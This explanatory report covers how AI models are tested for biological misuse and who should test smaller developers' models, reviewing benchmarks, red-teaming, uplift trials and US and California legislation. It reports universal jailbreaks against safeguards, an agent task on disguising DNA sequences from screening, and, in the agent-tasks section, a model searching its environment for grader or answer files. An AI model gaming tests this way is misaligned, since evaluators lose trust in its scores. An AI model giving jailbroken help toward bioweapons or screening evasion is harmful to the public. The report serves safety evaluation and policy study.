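# Government and nonprofit biosecurity testing for smaller AI developers

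## How AI models are tested for biological misuse

Biological misuse testing measures how far an AI model could help someone cause harm with a pathogen or toxin, and how well the model's safeguards prevent that. The largest AI companies do some of this testing themselves and let government institutes and nonprofit evaluators do additional tests, often before the public can use the model (pre-deployment testing). Whether smaller developers could get the same testing depends largely on what the tests involve, since some run automatically while others need recruited volunteers and expert graders. A smaller developer here means any developer outside the few large companies that have standing testing agreements with a government.

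According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a news report of September 2026, terrorist groups, lone attackers or states could misuse AI to design biological weapons, create viruses or spread existing pathogens. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, so a developer cannot remove biology from a model without losing much of its medical value. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that there was no scientific consensus on how large the danger is. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research organisation RAND, pointed out that nobody can run an experiment in which a person actually builds a bioweapon. Every available test therefore measures a stand-in for the harm, such as knowledge, a step of computer work, a refusal or a written plan.

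Four organisations do much of the outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has studied more than 30 frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its US counterpart, CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as biosecurity, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, writes biological tests, licenses them to large developers and assesses models before release (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*). RAND, a US nonprofit, measures the leading models' knowledge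 of biology and studies how governments should respond.

### Capability and safeguards

A model's capability is what it can do without safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that restrict it: training that makes it refuse harmful requests, filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and monitoring that lets the company ban users.

A model with deep knowledge of virology and strict refusal training will look harmless to a tester who only asks it questions, because it will decline to answer. But by December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The answers AISI extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards, so a guarded model's low score is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from it.

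Testers ask for a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without refusals or filters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the guardrails on a public product can hide the upper limit of a model's ability, and that its rate limits can leave a tester with too few answers for sound statistics. With access to both the helpful-only and public versions, a tester can measure capability directly and then see how much the safeguards reduce it. Giving this access is risky for a company, because a dishonest tester could use the helpful-only model for an attack, and anything a tester learns about the filters would help an attacker if it leaked.

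### Automated question sets

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. A script submits the questions to the model and grades its responses. Specialists have to write the questions and keep them private, because a model trained on the answers will score well regardless of its ability in biology. Once the questions are written, any competent engineer who can query the model can run the test.

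SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the set that Mueller and Donoughe call the leading reference point for discussion of AI and biological risk. Each question describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory and offers a list of statements about it, and the model must pick out all the correct ones. The questions concern methods with some potential for misuse but leave out explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a startup that released its first open-weight model in November 2026 (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify), gives the scoring rule:

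$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{S}_i = S_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $S_i$ is the set of correct statements for question $i$, and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the model chose. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so a model gets no credit for a question if it misjudges even one statement. With four to ten statements per question, blind guessing would answer a question correctly at best about 7% of the time, and usually far less.

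The rule also lowers people's scores, which helps explain why virology experts scored only 21.1% on the text-only questions of the current version. Cai (2025) said in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, that OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the median virologist on an early version, with each virologist working within their own narrow field. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 172 require images. Reflection AI tested 13 open models on the other 107. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest at 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable, but models have plainly gone from matching experts to scoring more than twice as high, even among models that anyone can download. Models have made similar progress on AISI's private set of over 280 open-ended biology questions, where they passed the PhD-level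 baseline of 38% in early 2024 and beat it by up to 60% in relative terms by the end of 2025.

Such a score shows that a model can troubleshoot on paper, but not whether a person could act on its advice. Cai conceded that a single question and answer misses the back-and-forth of real use. In Reflection's runs of the virology test, a refusal also counted as a wrong answer, so a model with strong safeguards would have scored low even if it could have answered correctly.

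A question set can also test safeguards, if the tester marks refusals instead of correctness. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, present SecureBio's set of this type: 542 prompts by 15 specialists with doctorates, each of which had to survive three rounds of expert review. They fall into three categories:

- 249 prompts seek the narrow band of information that could contribute to a catastrophe. Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse these for all general users, and developers to remove the material from training data.
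- 149 concern legitimate but exploitable research, which they would open to verified scientists only.
- 144 are harmless, though some touch on sensitive subjects, and a model should answer them.

Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt in the set ten times on 52 models from 10 developers, and a panel of three AI models judged whether each answer contained the substance requested. The models correctly refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 risky prompts, and no open-weight model refused more than 47.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts, while most models answered almost all of them. Hosted models' scores also changed over time. When the team repeated the test on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had gained 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5 had lost 15.

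A refusal score measures how often a model declines direct questions. The panel did not check whether the answers were correct, and nobody tried to trick the models into answering. The score also depends on who runs the test. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the model that scored 47.1% with SecureBio, scored 61.3% when Reflection AI used the same release of the prompts with different judges and settings. A published model's weights do not change, so the gap almost certainly comes from how the two teams ran and marked the test. NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI to agree a minimum standard for reporting such results, because readers can easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between models.

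### Agent tasks with software tools

An AI agent is a model that can use software over many steps. It writes code, searches databases, looks at the results and tries again. Agent tasks test whether the model can carry out a piece of biological work itself. If it can, a user might not need specialist training.

SecureBio's ABC-Bench has several such tasks. In one, the agent plans how to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. Another measures whether the agent can disguise a sequence from the software that screens DNA orders. Reflection AI gave its agents ten sequences for each task, a sealed computing environment and up to two and a half hours per attempt. Three models succeeded at fragment design every time, and Beam succeeded in 82.1% of completed attempts. Disguising sequences was harder. The best model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company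 Moonshot, averaged 46.2% of the available marks, and Beam averaged 27.9%. Nobody ordered any DNA, so only software checks and a panel of AI judges assessed the designs, and ten sequences is a small sample. In 2025, AISI found that agents could fetch the right sequences for plasmids (rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from online databases but struggled to complete a design from end to end.

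Running these tasks requires engineers who can build a secure environment and biologists who can tell a workable design from one that only looks plausible. The tester also needs enough access to connect tools to the model and let it work for hours. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the usual caps on an agent's computing changes the capability that testers measure, so a tester on a small budget may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. Someone also has to read the transcripts to check how the model reached its answers. Beam searched its environment for files that looked like graders or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but a less careful set-up might have let it score without doing the biology.

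### Expert attacks on safeguards

In an expert attack, often called red-teaming, specialists pose as malicious users and try to get harmful help from the protected model. They need access to the finished system with every filter switched on, as the public will use it, whereas a capability test requires the model with its filters off. Knowing how the filters work helps them decide where to look for weaknesses. Some of the team must know how to break AI systems, and others must know enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer.

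Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) had broken into every system they tried, so the effort an attack takes is a more useful measure than a pass or fail result. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers broke into the first in 10 minutes of expert time, using a publicly known technique. The second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. The attacks then worked on 98% and 89% of biological misuse requests, respectively, though AISI cautions that an answer may still be wrong, or useless to a novice.

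Hours of expert effort are still an unreliable measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with software that can search for jailbreaks no longer needs seven hours of a specialist's time.

### Trials that compare people

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources, such as an internet search. Organisers assign some participants to use the model and others to work without it, then compare the results. Of the available tests, uplift trials come closest to measuring whether a model would help someone misuse biology, but they are also the most expensive. Organisers must recruit participants, build a marking scheme, hire experts to grade the work and, for practical tasks, provide a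 laboratory. They also need the same version of the model throughout, ideally without safeguards if the aim is to measure capability.

AISI ran a trial in which people with no scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If a quarter of the internet group had succeeded, that odds ratio would imply a success rate of about 61% in the model group. This is a large effect on written protocols, but a randomised trial of novices in a real laboratory, with models from mid-2025, found no statistically significant overall gain.

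Small trials can mislead in either direction. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user who scored 56 accounted for most of the difference. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial provides too little evidence to support that conclusion. It had no group working without a model, and for a rare catastrophic harm, the one participant who scored 56 may matter more than the average. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues more generally that people base decisions on uplift trials without knowing where a trial's assumptions stop applying.

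### From access agreement to report

Government testers work under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI, before it was renamed, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover pre-deployment evaluations and joint research. Before an outside evaluation begins, the developer and the tester agree on confidentiality, which versions of the model the tester will see, and how much access the tester will have. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access (sending prompts and reading answers), grey-box access (some view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words) and white-box access (full access, including the ability to train the model further). They suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and that white-box access suits a large increase in capability.

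The developer then opens temporary accounts or provides a secure interface, and ideally names one person to handle the tester's questions. Testers get anywhere from under a week to more than 20 working days. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a major release from one of the richest companies in the field. A screening test is a short, mostly automated round used only to decide whether a model needs more attention. A full evaluation is an expert-led assessment of both capabilities and safeguards that takes weeks and needs deep access. Question sets suit screening, and agent tasks and expert attacks follow if the scores justify them. New uplift trials rarely fit into a release schedule.

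Testers compare the results with expert baselines and earlier models, then report to the developer. The developer may strengthen safeguards, restrict access, add monitoring or change its release plans. If it changes the safeguards, someone should try to bypass them again. The public usually sees a summary at most, and AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, for good reason.

### Four kinds of smaller developer

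This procedure developed around large companies with closed models. RUSI (2026), the British defence think tank, studied how to give outside testers secure access, but it covered only closed frontier systems and left out the open-source and specialised models that smaller developers often build. What a tester can usefully do depends on the kind of developer.

The easiest case is a startup that sells access to its own closed model. Like a large company, it can give testers versions with and without safeguards. Because the model stays on servers the startup controls, the startup can fix weaknesses that testers find before or after release.

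A publisher of open weights cannot patch copies already in circulation, and anyone who downloads the model can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off its filters. The capability of the model without safeguards therefore matters most, and it needs to be tested before release. Later tests still inform governments. For example, NIST's centre assessed GLM-5.2 after its release on 16 June 2026, with the weights already public.

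A third kind of firm fine-tunes another company's model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own data. Most of the capability comes from the original model, so the useful test is whether the extra training has added hazardous knowledge or weakened the refusals. Testers could learn much of this by running the same question sets on the model before and after fine-tuning. But if the original developer still hosts the model, the fine-tuning firm probably has no helpful-only version to give a tester.

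Academic and nonprofit groups build biological AI models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than mainly from text. A virology quiz is little use for testing a model that produces protein designs. SecureBio's ABLE tests examine whether an AI agent can use such models, and Mueller and Donoughe report that agents use them effectively but apply their knowledge inconsistently over a long design task. The safeguards for these models also differ. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute found that removing hazardous data before training worked well on open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo the effect. It also tested whether coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information, because restricting access to a tool achieves little if others can reconstruct it from the paper.

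One objection to requiring tests before release is that it favours large companies. The work in a full evaluation depends on the model and the tests, and hardly at all on the developer's income. A large company already has safety staff, lawyers who can negotiate access and a contact at AISI or CAISI. A firm of ten people may have none of these, and a month's wait for a tester could make it miss a product launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that even frontier companies may lack staff with the time or experience to set up secure access. On this view, a testing rule protects established firms from competition, even if unintentionally. The objection has limits, since the startup Reflection AI ran six of SecureBio's tests itself, but Reflection trains on more than 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and is not a typical small firm. Exempting smaller developers would remove the burden but leave their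 models unchecked. The alternative is a shared service, funded by government or philanthropy, that would test their models at little or no cost to them.

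## Four views on who should test smaller developers' models

Supporters of a free shared service want government and nonprofit testers to serve any developer that asks. A second group would reserve those testers for the most capable models, and a third would have private firms do the work under a government licence. Sceptics see little point in subsidising tests that still take up a small firm's time when scientists dispute the danger. Some people draw on more than one of these views. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025), a submission to the US government from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gives arguments for the first three.

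### Public testing for any developer that asks

Nobody appears to have proposed this view in full. The case for it draws on several partial proposals and runs as follows:

1. A pandemic would harm people who never used the model, so most of the benefit of a biological test goes to strangers. A developer that has to pay for the test bears the whole cost and will buy too little testing.
2. Good tests depend on secret questions and on specialists whom a small firm cannot easily hire for a few weeks' work.
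3. If governments, investors or customers expect a test that a small firm cannot get, the expectation shuts the firm out of the market.
4. Government or philanthropy should therefore fund testers that serve any developer on request.

Hopkins and colleagues want the US government's testing centre to develop a standard set of tests for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as designing viruses that escape immunity. AI companies had told them repeatedly that they wanted the government to signal which biological risks mattered most. Firms without enough biosecurity expertise struggle to check a model against "a wide array of possible biological threats". An outside provider could run the standard tests for many developers, so that each would not have to invent its own. Hopkins and colleagues expect this to increase "opportunities for market entry", though it is unclear whether they mean entry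 for AI developers, testers or both. Their plan for the test set does not entitle any developer to a test or specify who would pay.

Other proposals address how testing is funded. The AI developer Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026, which is quoted at length in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislature. The framework calls for government or pooled funding so that evaluators can stay "financially independent of any given developer", and for help for new organisations that want to become evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that the leading AI companies pay into a fund that chooses and pays the assessors. Both proposals are designed to stop developers from influencing their own testers rather than to get small firms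 tested, although either fund could pay for that too.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, comes close to creating an open testing service. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes a testbed, under section 401, in which national laboratories and NIST would work with public and private organisations to evaluate AI systems. A startup could in principle take part, but the laboratories would have to charge for their resources unless the Secretary of Commerce waived the fee. Another section would provide data and computing power for AI development to researchers and small private organisations, among others. The sponsors accept that the public may subsidise small firms' AI work, but they have not applied the idea to biological testing.

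The argument's claim that small firms cannot buy secret tests is only partly true, since SecureBio licenses its question sets and Reflection AI ran six of SecureBio's tests in-house. But each new holder of a test adds to the risk of a leak, so a seller has to choose its customers carefully. A public tester that runs the questions itself can serve many developers without giving them the answers.

The first premise, that firms will buy too little testing, conflicts with another claim in the Johns Hopkins submission, that outside testing pays for itself by making customers trust the product. The submission's main example is the DNA synthesis industry, where the US companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences also lead the market. If the same held for AI, small developers would pay for tests without a subsidy. The example does not establish that testing pays for itself, because large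 companies can more easily afford screening and may have become leaders for other reasons.

The entry-barrier premise is weak under current US law, since no measure described below requires a developer with revenue under $500 million to get an outside test. It would be much stronger under the rule that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026. He called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for every model above a threshold of computing power, covering four subjects, including biological weapons. A well-funded startup could cross that threshold long before it had much revenue. It would then need an outside test by law, and could not release its model if the testers were busy with larger clients.

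### Public testing for the most capable models only

One view is that public testers should concentrate on the strongest models. Few people have the skills to run a full evaluation, and testing weak models leaves them less time for strong ones. If the strongest models carry most of the risk, public testers reduce more danger by focusing on them. New abilities also tend to appear in these models first, so testing them gives governments some warning before other developers catch up.

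Hopkins and colleagues want the government centre to remain the hub for biological evaluation, decide which models need which tests, and begin with abilities that could lead to a mass-casualty event. They think testing every model for every harmful ability is impossible, and they warn that a general duty to guard against biological risk would push nervous companies into running dozens of expensive tests. A narrow focus, they argue, could let most AI development "flourish unencumbered". If demand still exceeded the centre's capacity, it would certify outside evaluators to take the excess.

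The US centre's resources in 2026 support the premise that testing capacity is scarce. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the middle of that year, put the centre's funding at about $15 million, with the UK institute receiving almost six times as much and employing more than three times the staff. An organisation of that size has to choose which models to test, and few people would have it start with the least capable.

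Choosing requires a measure of which models are "most capable", and the possible measures produce different results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance, counting a general-purpose system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. Amodei would use computing power, and most of the legislation uses revenue. A startup that publishes an open-weight model eight months behind the leaders is a frontier developer by performance, may or may not be one by computing power, and is almost certainly not one by revenue. Someone who wants public testers to concentrate on the most dangerous models should prefer the performance measure, but somebody has to test a model, at least briefly, to find out how it performs.

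The assumption that risk follows capability is also open to doubt, because risk depends partly on whether a model refuses dangerous requests. In its refusal tests, SecureBio found far weaker safeguards on open-weight models than on the best closed ones. An attacker may get more help from a slightly less capable model that answers freely than from the most capable one.

Another problem is that public testers who always follow the frontier stop examining a given level of ability at about the time smaller developers reach it. In March 2025 Hopkins and colleagues wrote that the frontier models of the day could not yet lead to high-consequence biological harm. By the summer of 2026, models that anyone could download had outscored virology experts on a written test. A defender of concentration can reply that the testers have already learned what that level of ability means and need not learn it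 again from each new model. This is a good reply for capability but not for safeguards, because each developer builds its own, and a test of one company's filters reveals little about another's.

### Licensed private evaluators

Supporters of private evaluation see weaknesses in leaving testing to either companies or governments. Companies have a poor record of "grading their own homework", as Brundage and colleagues put it, and much of the relevant evidence is confidential, so outsiders cannot judge a company from what it publishes. If governments did all the testing, they would need enough expertise, staff and speed to keep up with the industry. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a mix of for-profit and nonprofit auditors with deep access to company information. A body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US nonprofit that supervises the auditors of listed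 companies, would oversee these auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Government would approve the body's standards.

The draft Great American AI Act rests on similar reasoning. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Congresswoman Lori Trahan's staff describe private evaluators as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They offer no evidence for this, and a private firm that depends on a few large clients may not be agile in the ways that matter.

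A better argument for licensed private evaluators is that a government would find it harder to silence a dozen of them than one office. Transformer reported that the White House removed the new head of the US centre four days into his job in April 2026, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. A government would still have some power over private evaluators, because it could revoke their licences.

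Some industry groups also want formal rules for any AI auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations opposed AB 1405, California's auditor registration bill. They wrote that the existing market for AI audits was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards, professional rules and resources. They wanted auditors to have certified credentials and to face legal consequences for misconduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them and how.

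Licensing private evaluators can help developers decide which ones to trust, but it does not increase the number of trained virologists. Private evaluators would recruit from the same small group of specialists as SecureBio and the government institutes, and could probably pay more. Some contributors to the Brundage proposal work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, and their employers could also gain from a larger market.

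### Whom the US bills and laws cover

Four American measures put parts of this view into legal form. The most ambitious is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June 2026. Section 112 would create "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), private bodies that the US centre would license and oversee. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large frontier developers would have to retain one. Twice a year the IVO would check whether the developer was complying with the Act and judge whether its plans for catastrophic risk were adequate. It would have access to staff, records and unredacted documents, and report to the centre.

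The definitions determine who has to do this. In the text by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A large frontier developer meets the same computing test and had revenue above $500 million. The result is three tiers:

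- Above $500 million, a developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and retain an IVO.
- Between $50 million and $500 million, it must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the centre of serious safety incidents, but needs no IVO.
- At $50 million or less, it has none of these duties, however capable its model.

Neither a startup with a closed model nor a publisher of open weights would face the audits until its revenue grew. The draft is unclear about firms that fine-tune another company's model. It counts the original training run and any later modifications by "the developer of such model", but doesn't specify when a fine-tuning firm becomes that developer. Biological AI models probably fall outside the draft, because it covers only models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, and a protein-design model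 meets none of these criteria.

The draft may never become law. It would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models for a period of three years. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that nobody had formally introduced the draft, and that its limits on state legislation had nearly ended its chances in the current Congress. The sponsors were trying to pass some of its provisions separately.

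Illinois's SB 315 uses the same revenue threshold, requiring developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially followed the law, on any material departures from it, and on internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. By 1 July 2026 the legislature had passed it and Governor Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it, according to the California committee's analysis.

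California's two laws, which the governor approved in September 2026, take a lighter approach. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating expert auditors as IVOs. No developer has to hire one, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer that does may pay the IVO at market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the findings. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presented it as a response to federal inaction. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

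A stronger version of the bill in June would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, with one seat for a business of fewer than 100 workers. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards across every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and only requires the agency to consult startups "as appropriate". Small firms therefore lost a guaranteed vote on the standards, but the standards also became less of a threat to them.

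AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls a developer needs in order to comply with state law, so a nonprofit that only tests models on virology would probably not have to register. The agency that would supervise auditors estimated that a July 2025 version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees would offset part of this public cost, and auditors could pass the fees on to their clients.

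| Measure | Status | Developers that must get an outside check | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Audit and risk assessment by a licensed IVO, twice a year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Through the legislature, awaiting signature on 1 July 2026 | Those with large foundation models and revenue above $500 million | Independent compliance audit, every year |
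| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | None | Voluntary assessment; the state sets criteria for IVOs by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | None | No new check; auditors must register from 2029 |

Private evaluation in this form changes little for smaller developers. A small firm may hire an evaluator, but it has no duty to do so and no help paying for one, and evaluators will seek business first from the large companies that must hire them. An audit also may not include a biological test of the model. An IVO could check a developer's records, find that the company had run suitable tests and responded sensibly to the results, and finish without asking the model any virology questions. Checking the records may be enough for a large company with its own biosecurity team, but a ten-person startup may have no tests on record and would need someone to run them.

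The licensing approach could reach smaller developers if someone else paid for the testing. For example, a government could license private evaluators and give small firms vouchers to hire them. This would suit anyone who cares more about whether small developers' models get tested than about who employs the testers.

### Doubts about subsidised testing

Sceptics accept that a subsidy removes the fee but deny that the fee was the main problem. Scientists disagree about how much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons, as David Relman has said. If a government offers to test every small developer's model for that danger, investors and customers may take the offer as official confirmation that the danger is real. Giving outsiders deep access to a model is also slow and risky, whoever funds the test. Even a subsidised test therefore takes up a small firm's time, exposes it to risk and may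 harm its reputation, all to check for a danger that remains unproven. Sceptics think it would be better to leave small developers alone until the evidence improves.

No single person or group cited here makes this whole argument. The trade associations come closest, but in the objections the committee quotes, they criticize auditing rules in general and do not dispute the biological risk. The most relevant objection is the Chamber's complaint about the June version of SB 813. The Chamber asked whether the planned standards would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks", which firms must follow in practice although no law requires it.

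The history of DNA synthesis shows how that can happen, though Hopkins and colleagues tell it as a success story. In 2006 a journalist ordered a small fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier, which exposed gaps in how companies checked orders. The industry's trade association came to support screening, and the federal government published guidance. In 2024 a federal framework required federally funded organisations to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met its standards. A voluntary practice had become a condition of selling to a large group of customers. That may well have been good policy, since the potential harm is so severe, but a small AI company has reason to doubt that a voluntary biological test will stay voluntary.

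Some current proposals would also push developers to get audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, and they see insurers as another source of pressure. Under SB 813, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to the relevant standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could therefore present its audit in court, and if it had none, its opponents may well point that out.

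The objection about time and delay is therefore serious whoever runs the tests, though it counts more against full evaluations than against screening tests. Sponsors of the Great American AI Act accept part of the objection. Trahan's office says the draft exempts startups, open-source developers and organisations with few resources from transparency reporting.

The objection that testing lends authority to a contested claim is weaker, because tests can also show that a model offers little help. A finding of low risk from a government laboratory would be more credible than a developer's own assurance. If small developers' models are as harmless as sceptics suppose, testing many of them is one of the few ways to show it. But the results would have to be published, and the halt to the US centre's publications in June 2026 gives sceptics some reason to doubt that they would be.

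### Five points of disagreement

Five questions separate these views, and evidence can go some way towards answering each:

- Which developers should a tester admit? If existing testers already accept small firms on request, an open service would be a modest expansion. If they choose their own subjects, it would be a different kind of institution.
- Do smaller developers' models need testing? The answer depends on whether they offer an attacker anything that is not already available from larger companies' models or from weights that people have already downloaded.
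- How many models could testers handle? The argument for concentrating on the frontier loses much of its force if a short screening test can clear most models without using up experts' time.
- What would it cost, and who should pay? A subsidy is easier to defend if a useful test costs thousands of dollars than if it costs millions.
- Can the tester stay independent? A private evaluator may depend on the developer's fee. A public tester that helps a small firm repair its safeguards may later have to judge its own advice.

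## Which developers the existing testers accept

The US and UK institutes choose the developers they work with, and neither appears to publish a way for a small firm to apply for a biological test. The European Union sets duties by rule but leaves developers to find their own testers. One new US programme accepts anyone's model but does not test for misuse. A service open to any small developer would therefore need admission rules, which the existing testers have so far operated without.

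### The US centre's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to sign voluntary testing agreements with the US centre, in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements were memoranda of understanding that gave the institute access to each company's "major new models" before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

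The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. They cover testing before and after release and allow for work in classified settings. CAISI said that developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that evaluators from other parts of government may take part. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that CAISI had renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. None of the five developers with announced agreements is small.

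NIST has not explained how it chose these five. Its announcements contain no threshold of computing power, capability or revenue. The 2024 announcement does link the work to voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the Biden administration, which suggests the institute began with companies the White House was already talking to.

The centre's stated remit is not restricted to large firms. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. A startup could write and ask for an agreement, but NIST describes no application procedure or criteria for accepting requests, so the outcome would depend on the staff's interest in the model and their available time.

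In 2026 it was also hard to tell from outside who was in charge of such decisions. In June a source told Axios that the centre had been instructed to take down its announcement of the May agreements shortly after posting it (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). Two sources told Transformer that testing continued after the removal. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre had no permanent director at the time, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. A startup seeking an agreement that autumn might have struggled to find out who could approve it.

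The centre also tests some models whose developers have not signed an agreement with it. Its remit includes assessing "adversary" systems and the adoption of foreign ones, and it can download open weights, as it did with GLM-5.2. Such an assessment isn't a service to the developer, and it comes too late to affect the release.

### The June 2026 order and the August framework

President Trump created another federal route to pre-deployment testing on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns hacking, and the text does not mention biology. The arrangement works as follows:

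1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together.

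All of this is voluntary, and under the order the section does not authorise a mandatory licence. The threshold depends on cyber capability, so a model that is excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking could fail to qualify. The order gives the US testing centre no role of its own, although the agencies must consult the director of NIST, the centre's parent body.

The framework that followed in August is harder to assess because the White House does not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed at White House meetings on 4 August, who said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either condition. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons. The framework excludes open models, and Axios' sources expected it to exclude many companies with less advanced systems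 too.

Even a small firm that qualified might find the terms difficult. The framework limits employees' access to the model during the 30-day review and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. If the limit applies to the developer's own staff, a startup with one product may have no other work for them that month, while a large company can move them to other projects. Officials also asked for versions as close as possible to the public release, which leaves little time to fix any problems found in the review.

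Critics of the exclusion of open models have focused mainly on competition with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that many of the best open models are Chinese. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the policy could help the developers of those models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replied that the framework is a way to cooperate before release and was never the right tool for Chinese models, whose use the government could restrict by other means.

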